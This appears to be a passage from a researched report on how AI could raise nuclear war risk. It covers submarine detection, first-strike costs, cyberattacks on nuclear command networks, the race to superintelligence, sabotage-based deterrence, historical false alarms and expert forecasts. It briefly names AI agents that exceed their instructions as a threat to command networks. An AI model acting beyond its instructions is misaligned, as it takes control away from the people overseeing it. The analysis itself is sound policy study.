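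Defenders also have cheap countermeasures. At sea they can broadcast recordings of a submarine to create false targets. On land they can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. AI might not recognise even an uncovered launcher. Winter-Levy thinks states probably have plenty of training images, partly from military parades. But Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, as summarised in War on the Rocks, think there are too few to teach a system to tell launchers from commercial trucks. Parade photographs also show little of how a launcher looks under camouflage in a forest.

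### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

The best reply to the sceptics comes from Pimpale (2026), who argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. On this view, AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage instead.

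A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. Research, development and overheads make up about 50% to 70% of spending in the accounts of the two example rocket companies. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes engineering work that AI might do but also materials, welding and assembly. At a third of its original price, the interceptor would still cost more than three times as much as the missile.

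A lower price would not solve missile defence's other problems. Attackers can add decoys, approach from unexpected directions or strike the defences themselves. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data that rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy also expects that a state facing a perfect missile defence would look for other ways to deliver a weapon, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

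Most defences against a disarming strike are ordinary nuclear measures, such as quieter submarines, decoys and a mixture of forces. *The Standstill Conundrum (2021)* notes that bombers are useful in such a mixture because commanders can recall them after take-off. These measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. They have also worked before against an opponent with a lead in detection. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

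The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. If AI produced several breakthroughs within a year or two, a state that takes a decade to design a submarine could not respond in time. Rivals could agree to leave each other's submarines alone, but Vaddi doubts that the United States would give up better detection. Although the United States wants other countries to have secure retaliatory forces in peacetime, it would want to destroy those forces in a nuclear war.

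### Less time to decide

The AI Frontiers article that proposed limits on hypersonic weapons mainly discusses boost-glide missiles, which a rocket accelerates before they glide and manoeuvre towards their target. Examples are Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and the American Dark Eagle. These missiles are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, so they can reduce a defender's warning time only by being detected later. The article claims that they leave leaders less than ten minutes, down from a normal margin of about 15 to 30 minutes.

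This probably overstates the change, because in Blair's timetable a president has only about seven minutes to deliberate even in an ordinary Russian attack. A glider also begins its flight on a rocket, which infrared satellites should detect as quickly as any other. The defender mainly loses the radar confirmation that would normally follow and a reliable idea of the target. That loss is still serious because it leaves leaders with one kind of sensor instead of two.

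Submarine-launched missiles, like gliders, can arrive with little warning. Pimpale notes that one on a flattened trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Russia and the United States have lived with the possibility of such attacks for decades, so the added danger from gliders depends on how many states deploy them and against which targets.

Any real loss of time would still be dangerous. Under pressure, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. According to the AI Frontiers article, many of the most dangerous American proposals during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came in the first few days, and officials dropped them only after further discussion. Shorter warning also leaves less time for a hotline call.

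Ordinary nuclear measures suit this problem well. They include a limit on gliders, better tracking from space, and a plan to absorb an attack before responding. The last two would also help against submarine missiles, whereas a ban on AI guidance would not. But a government that suspects a rival can find its hidden forces, such as submarines, will be reluctant to give up launch under attack.

### Attacks on command and control

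Ten launchers hidden in different places may still depend on the same order to fire. A failure in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could therefore keep all of them from firing, with much the same result as a detection breakthrough that exposed them all at once.

AI would not help much against the best-protected command posts. A bunker 700 metres underground could survive even a direct nuclear hit, so knowing its location is of little use. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the more plausible route. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or disrupt the transmission of orders, perhaps just long enough for an attacker to find and destroy the launchers. A LawAI commentary similarly argues that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not networked, but that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

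The attacker would face some of the best-defended networks in the world, with backup channels that use different frequencies and software. It would probably need to stay inside them undetected for a long time. It also couldn't test its malware on the real system, since a test might look like the start of a war. A simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a secret network. The defender would have AI too, and nobody knows whether AI will favour cyber defence or attack.

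Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Both arrangements make an attack on the leadership less attractive, but a crew or a machine that loses contact because of a fault could mistake the silence for a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

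An enemy could also use AI to target nuclear personnel. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Several worried about the data that phones, apps and brokers hold on people who work with nuclear weapons. AI could use it to identify thousands of them and send each a tailored threat, deception or distraction. One interviewee described "digital decimation", attacks that an enemy would prepare over years and that would cut retaliatory capability by 10% or more when activated.

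A loss of that size would not disarm a country by itself. If each launcher has a 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives rises from 35% with ten launchers to 39% with nine. The effect would be much larger if the people affected relayed orders to all the launchers. The interviews show what specialists worry about, not how likely such an attack is.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks at five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from Ukraine, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect faster and more numerous autonomous weapons to make such attacks easier, and to threaten command systems as well as the nuclear weapons themselves. Russia did not respond to Ukraine's attack with nuclear weapons, so attacks on nuclear-capable forces do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But bombers parked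 in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear force to hit, and Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. A strike that cut its leaders off from those forces would be much more alarming.

An intrusion could start a war even if it disables nothing, because a government that finds foreign code in its command network during a crisis cannot easily tell spying from preparation for a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems, and so overestimates its own strength.

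Ordinary nuclear measures, such as separate networks, spare channels and dispersed command posts, limit the damage from any intrusion, whether by a person or an AI system. They do less to counter the speed at which AI can find software flaws, or agents that exceed their instructions. Those problems call for AI-enabled cyber defence and controls on the agents, and some people also propose banning autonomous attacks on NC3.

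### The race for advanced AI

Rivalry over AI could lead to war even between states whose nuclear forces were safe for now. States would be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The first state to succeed might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate all the others. A government that expects a rival to gain this advantage may see waiting as more dangerous than acting.

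In earlier arms races, states could accept being behind. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about a sixth as many warheads. AI Frontiers' article argues that leaders would not accept a similar gap in AI, because they fear that a rival's lead would be permanent. The gap is also hard to measure. Inspectors and spies can count missiles, but nobody can reliably predict how much an AI model would help on a battlefield.

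States that feared a permanent loss of power have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless computing. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 because it feared a shift in the balance of power, and governments might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and could become the site of a war between China and the United States anyway.

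Whether racing makes sense depends partly on how each side expects the other to behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game between two states. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

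They then reduce the value of a race between two states to 1 point for each state, because a race increases the danger of nuclear war, misaligned AI and other disasters. They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. A rival could steal the leading model, and an AI system that can easily defeat today's technology might not defeat another AI system that is only slightly weaker. They conclude that, with these values, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

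The revised game still gives each state a reason to race if it has any doubt about its rival. A state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 points whether it races or not. But if the rival will race with probability *q*, racing is worth 3 − 2*q* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a rough ranking, and acknowledge that a disaster such as human extinction might be worse than a rival's dominance. If mutual racing were worth less than zero, holding back would be the better reply to a rival that raced. Otherwise each state needs good evidence that the other is holding back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise verification and penalties for breaking an agreement.

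They also argue that racing to AGI can create a competitor where there was none. A government that races because it expects a race may convince the other side that it must race too. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warned the United States against provoking it.

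### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to stop a race to superintelligence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to building superintelligence. The threatening power would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and strike data centres with physical weapons only as a last resort. If everyone believed the threat, nobody would try to build superintelligence, and the world would have more time to make AI safe.

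The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, which is usually easy to recognise, whereas MAIM would be meant to prevent research past a certain point. States might disagree about where that point was or whether a secret project had passed it. The leaders of every major power would also have to understand and believe the threat. Better algorithms and chips might eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so even a successful threat would probably slow progress only for a while.

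Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. AI companies need stronger protection to keep rivals from stealing their models, but it would also make sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that missile strikes might then become the only credible threat, and that a state might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden project was inside. Because a country under attack cannot be sure what an incoming ballistic missile carries, it could mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear attack.

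Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the proposal, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves the most serious consideration if there is strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent. But such a crisis would also give a threatened government the strongest motive to strike first and the least time to check its information.

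Ordinary nuclear measures can reduce the pressure behind both preventive war and strikes on AI projects. Winter-Levy argues that a country with secure retaliatory forces would remain very hard to dominate, even if its rival had far better AI. The rival would still have to fear nuclear retaliation if it threatened the country's territory or its government's survival. A government confident that its submarines could retaliate therefore has less to lose by falling behind in AI, and less reason to start a war over it.

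That reassurance works only if leaders expect their deterrent to withstand AI they have not yet seen. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They are less confident, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A government that shares their uncertainty would want verifiable limits on its rival's AI programme, however many submarines it had.

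## Past close calls and expert forecasts

Arguments about submarines, command networks and an AI race describe how AI might lead to nuclear war, but not how likely a war is. Evidence on likelihood comes from crises and false alarms since 1945, and from forecasts by nuclear specialists and forecasters with good track records.

### Five incidents

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges around a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost radio contact with Moscow. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew. In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, refused.

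On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

A faulty computer chip caused the next American alarm, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages with zeros in the field for incoming missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Screens showed two missiles, then 220, in no sensible pattern. Bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

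On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he did not trust the new equipment and doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway and thought it was a Trident missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket, launched to study the aurora. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but nobody had passed the notice to the operators. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not order a launch, and trackers soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

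| Incident | Would better machine analysis have helped? | What would have removed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Probably not. Software that inferred war from explosions and radio silence would have agreed with the captain. | A lock on the torpedo that opens only with a code from Moscow |
| Test data, 1979 | Yes, if it compared the screens with the raw sensor data. A model that took in the test data would have repeated the error. | Separate computers for tests |
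| Faulty chip, 1980 | It would have added little, because ordinary error-checking could catch the altered numbers. | Error-checking in every message |
| Petrov, 1983 | It could have gone either way. A model that knew this kind of glare might have dismissed it, and one that didn't might have confirmed an attack. | A second satellite watching from another angle |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Perhaps, by working out the rocket's path sooner. | A launch notice that goes straight to the radar operators |

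Most of these fixes are cheap and have nothing to do with AI, but each one corrects a single fault that hardly anyone had foreseen. A policy of waiting out a reported attack would have made all four false alarms far less dangerous, whatever had caused them. This broad effect is the main historical support for the nuclear-risk framing. The policy would not have helped on the submarine, where the captain believed the fighting had already started.

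The incidents also suggest that AI could make false alarms harder to catch. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check a false warning against sensors that the fault had not affected. Petrov had no such check for several minutes and relied on his doubts about the machine. If one AI model had merged all the data, comparing sensors would have been harder, and automation bias might have made an officer less willing to doubt the result.

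### What the record can and cannot show

Modern AI played no part in any of these incidents, so keeping AI out of warning systems would leave a real danger in place. It is unclear how large that danger is, partly because nobody knows how close the incidents came to war. Petrov, for example, could not launch anything himself. For a false report from him to start a nuclear war, his superiors would have had to believe it, and the Soviet leadership would have had to decide to fire before any warhead landed.

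Counts of close calls also vary widely. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compares six lists. The Future of Life Institute lists 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016, and Chatham House lists 12 between 1962 and 2002. Bruno Tertrais lists three between 1945 and 2017, because he counts only cases in which somebody very seriously considered using nuclear weapons. If each incident had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of at least one doing so would be 71% with 24 incidents, 46% with 12 and 14% with three. The 5% is invented for illustration, and although historians can debate the right count, archives don't record the true probability.

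The archives are also incomplete. John Bordne, a US missile technician, claimed that crews at four sites on Okinawa received orders to fire in October 1962, and that their captain held back because he suspected a mistake. Others dispute his account, and the authorities have never released records that would settle it. Much less is public about close calls in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea. The best-documented incidents come from the US-Soviet rivalry, when sensors were older and warning systems had no AI, so they are weak evidence of how often a modern warning system will fail or how officers will react when it does.

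Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That counts against very high estimates of the risk, though less strongly than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is *r*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without a war | Chance of war within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
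|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 82% | 2.5% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 13% | 22% | 47% | 72% |

The 81 years without a nuclear attack since Nagasaki would be about six times as likely if the annual risk were 0.25% as if it were 2.5%. This record does not rule out the higher figure, which would still give a 13% chance of 81 years without an attack. It is also weak evidence about next year if the risk has changed.

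Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* uses flight delays to explain how risk accumulates. A traveller with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious delay on each flight has a 63% chance of at least one such delay over a hundred flights. The chance is not 100% because some travellers have several delays and others have none.

This arithmetic assumes that the annual risk is known and constant. Someone who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.25% or 2.5% can estimate the chance of war within 50 years by compounding each rate separately and averaging the results, 12% and 72%, to get 42%. Compounding the average rate, 1.375%, gives 50%, which is too high because it ignores the slight evidence each peaceful year provides that the lower rate is the true one.

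### Estimates of the annual risk

The range in the table comes from the 80,000 Hours profile of nuclear weapons, which collected estimates published since 2000. Those estimates typically put the risk of any kind of nuclear war at 0.25% to 2.5% a year, or very roughly 20% to 80% over the rest of the century. 80,000 Hours' own guess is that figures above 1% are a little too high for an average year.

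Part of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the surveys asked about different events. Williams and colleagues list several of these surveys. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists about any use of nuclear weapons in combat. A 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar asked about a nuclear attack, while the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) asked in 2015 about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War.

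The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. One question was whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth, which would mean roughly 800 million deaths. The participants included "superforecasters", who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier prediction contests. Also in 2022, professional forecasters working for the prediction platform Metaculus assessed whether the war in Ukraine would lead to nuclear war. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), they put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, similar to their estimate of the annual risk during the Cold War.

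| Who forecast | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's survey, 11 nuclear experts (1997) | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar survey, 79 security experts (2005) | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 50 security experts (2015) | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| Metaculus, professional forecasters (2022) | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
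| Tournament, 12 experts (2022) | Nuclear weapons cut the population by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters (2022) | Same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 110 experts (2024) | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 41 superforecasters (2024) | Same | 1% | about 0.05% |

The PS21 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues give it as 5% over 25 years in their text but as 6.8% by 2030 in their table. The period covered by the Lugar forecast has ended without an attack. That doesn't refute the forecast, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

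Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a nuclear war that kills 800 million people a slightly higher annual chance than those in the 2024 study gave one that kills 10 million. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The two groups were different, and the first made its forecasts in the early months of the war in Ukraine, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. Even so, estimates for such rare events are clearly too imprecise to distinguish an annual risk of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. Scouras (2019) similarly describes both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*.

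### The study of risk to 2045

Williams and colleagues describe their 2024 study, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, as the largest survey of nuclear specialists' forecasts so far. They define a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. A single bomb on a battlefield and most limited exchanges would not count.

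The team recruited experts by emailing 514 people and advertising through professional networks. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 171 people who qualified, 110 completed the first survey, as did 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, making them a more careful exercise than a typical opinion poll.

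The experts' median estimate was 5%, but they disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public had a median of 10%. Participants with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates emphasised deterrence and the decades without nuclear use, and some thought 10 million deaths would require an exchange large enough to hit major cities.

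Neither group is clearly more reliable. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions that resolve within one to six months. Experts know more about nuclear weapons but may be more worried than most people, since worry is one reason to enter the field. As a partial test, each participant also guessed the median expert's answers. The experts who were worst at guessing their colleagues' forecast of catastrophe had their own median forecast of 25%, far above the rest. But experts who were good at guessing colleagues' answers on nearer-term events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the test is inconclusive.

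The survey was only in English and had few participants from Russia, China or the Koreas. Most of the experts worked in universities or think tanks rather than governments or armed forces, and people who have served in a warning centre might judge the chance of a false alarm differently.

Participants also estimated the chance of three kinds of nuclear explosion before 2030, excluding tests. The study calls an explosion deliberate if leaders attack with accurate information, inadvertent if they attack because of a false alarm, and accidental if it happens without any order from leaders. The median expert put the chances at 1%, 1.3% and 1% respectively, and the median superforecaster at 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. So the experts thought an inadvertent explosion about as likely as a deliberate one, while the superforecasters thought it one-fifth as likely. AI's effect on warning systems matters a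 great deal if the experts are right, but its effect on decisions to attack deserves more of the attention if the superforecasters are.

War between nuclear powers worried both groups more than most technical developments did. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 and thought it would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 2.3. The median participant would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will undermine deterrence by exposing submarines, although some participants thought detection would matter, and the question covered only the years to 2030.

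A pilot study in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) compared skilled forecasters with subject experts and used the extent of their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The 2045 results appeared again in an article on judgmental forecasting that was presented at a Harvard Kennedy School seminar in October 2025. The abstract, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%. Participants gave those answers between March and August 2024, before the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the end of New START and two years of rapid progress in AI.

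### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known measure of the danger, though it is not a forecast. Midnight stands for apocalypse, and on 27 January 2026 the clock moved from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board sets it every year in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock dates from 1947, and its hands move according to whether the Science and Security Board thinks the world has dealt with threats to civilisation (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

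The Doomsday Clock does not give a probability, because it defines neither an event nor a period in which the event might happen. Its scale has no fixed meaning either. The clock was set at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, and the board has more recently switched from counting minutes to seconds, according to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). Nobody claims that the danger is now 12 times as great, although 17 minutes is 12 times as long as the current 85 seconds.

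The Doomsday Clock cannot show how much of the nuclear danger comes from AI, because it combines several threats in one setting. The 2026 statement covers nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discusses AI mainly under the last of these. The Bulletin's board could move the hands closer to midnight because of disinformation or a failed climate summit even if nuclear risk had fallen. Well-informed people use the clock to express alarm, and it may be good at getting attention, but a government cannot use it to choose between measures.

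### What experts think policies would achieve

The 2045 study is more useful for that choice because its participants estimated how much particular policies would reduce the risk. One of the six general policies dealt with AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI models in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They would then agree to a moratorium on high-risk uses but could still use AI elsewhere in the system. The other five were ordinary nuclear measures, including a secure network to connect the leaders of all nuclear states in a crisis, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state would search its own systems for ways a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead to nuclear use.

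| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| All nuclear states ratify the test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole launch authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
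| No new nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The experts rated the AI policy as highly as failsafe reviews and thought it the most likely of the six to be adopted. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of the expected reduction in risk. For experts, the AI policy is slightly ahead at 4%, compared with 3.75% for the crisis network and 3% for the reviews. For superforecasters, the network is clearly ahead at 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the reviews and 0.6% for the AI policy.

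The order changes when a funder considers what extra money would achieve. Experts in the study thought that $500 million for a nonprofit campaigning for a policy would raise its chance of adoption from 20% to 30% for the AI policy, from 15% to 25% for the network and from 15% to 30% for the reviews. The extra expected cuts in risk are then 2%, 2.5% and 3%, respectively. On these figures, the AI policy ranks first without new funding but is the worst of the three uses for a large new grant. Superforecasters would still favour the network by a wide margin.

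These products are crude because each is the median of one set of answers multiplied by the median of another. Williams and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, partly because they did not ask about catastrophes that would kill far more than 10 million people. The comparison also leaves out an important alternative, giving up launch under attack, which was not among the six general policies. Only some of the participants who chose to answer on Russia and NATO were asked about it.

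### The missing number

None of these surveys isolates AI's share of nuclear risk, so they support neither the guess that AI may account for most of that risk nor the guess that it hardly matters. To measure that share, a survey would have to ask each participant for a second forecast for the same world without AI's contribution.

The answers about the AI policy suggest a minimum for AI's share of the risk, since a measure aimed only at AI can't remove more than that share. An expert who expects the policy to cut the risk by 20%, the median answer, should therefore put AI's share at 20% or more, and a superforecaster who expects a 7% cut should put it at 7% or more. The share could be higher because the policy wouldn't cover AI in other areas, including submarine hunting, conventional weapons and the race for advanced AI.

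But the experts may have credited the policy with other benefits. Five rival governments would need long technical talks to agree on such a framework, and those talks could build trust even if AI in NC3 turned out to be harmless. The experts may also have overrated any proposal that sounded sensible. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would imply a combined risk reduction of about 65%, but the median expert put it at 50%. Either the policies overlap or some of the separate estimates are too high. The 20% therefore suggests that specialists take AI in NC3 seriously, but it is only a loose estimate of how much risk AI in NC3 creates.

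In an earlier project, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), professional forecasters estimated a 20% chance that by 2028 the United States would make neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, an essential part of NC3 functions such as target selection or removing noise from signals. They gave a 15% chance for China.

Those figures look low because the question also required credible public reports of the change by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adding neural networks to its nuclear command system, and a 35% chance that the public would learn of it if it did, for a combined 21%. For China, the same forecaster's estimates were 70% and 15%, or about 10% combined. The forecaster therefore thought China was more likely than the United States to make the change, but that the public was less likely to learn of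 it.

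## How AI is used in nuclear forces and in verification

Secrecy limits any account of how nuclear-armed states use AI. Officials or specialists have described some software already in use. Other uses are known only from announcements that a company or agency is developing something, and much of the rest is inferred from what a state would have reason to do. Most of the available detail concerns the United States, which may be as much because it discloses more as because it uses AI more.

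### Software in American nuclear command

Automated nuclear warning is much older than modern AI. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces it to the 1950s, when computers in the SAGE air defence network turned radar data into tracks and guidance for interceptors. Early-warning radars soon relied on software to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns. By the 1970s, American satellites could automatically tell a missile plume's heat from the background.

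Specialists give conflicting accounts of whether AI is now part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. But the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that simpler forms of AI are already in use in areas such as early-warning sensors. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also assumed that some NC3 components contain AI. Neither document names a system. Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of AI, since a program that sorts heat signatures with simple statistics is AI in a broad sense but probably not what Shanahan meant.

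More is known about AI in the supporting parts of the nuclear system. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, explains in his roundtable essay that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite images, because there are too many for people to handle. Much American nuclear and conventional targeting relies on these images. Long thinks this use of machine learning has not produced risky results so far and may prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The agency that looks after American warheads uses AI to model how they age. An error there could mislead engineers, but they would have time to find it.

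Two projects relate more directly to warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. More recently, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such announcements are only weak evidence that the Pentagon has these capabilities, though they are good evidence that it wants them.

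General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. At a 2024 conference, he had called for research into the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI might bring into nuclear decisions. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

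### What section 1638 covers

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It named three ways this could happen: AI could compromise how the weapons work, the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

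Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Encode is a campaign group that helped to draft the section. But the 2022 nuclear policy had already required a human in the loop. Section 1638 is also weaker than the word "policy" suggests. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it in the entry *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* under a title that begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally gives to statements of opinion.

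The wording of section 1638 also leaves a gap, because the human actions it protects come after the president has decided. They stop software from turning an order into a launch on its own, but not from persuading the president to give the order. Encode reads the provision as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications.

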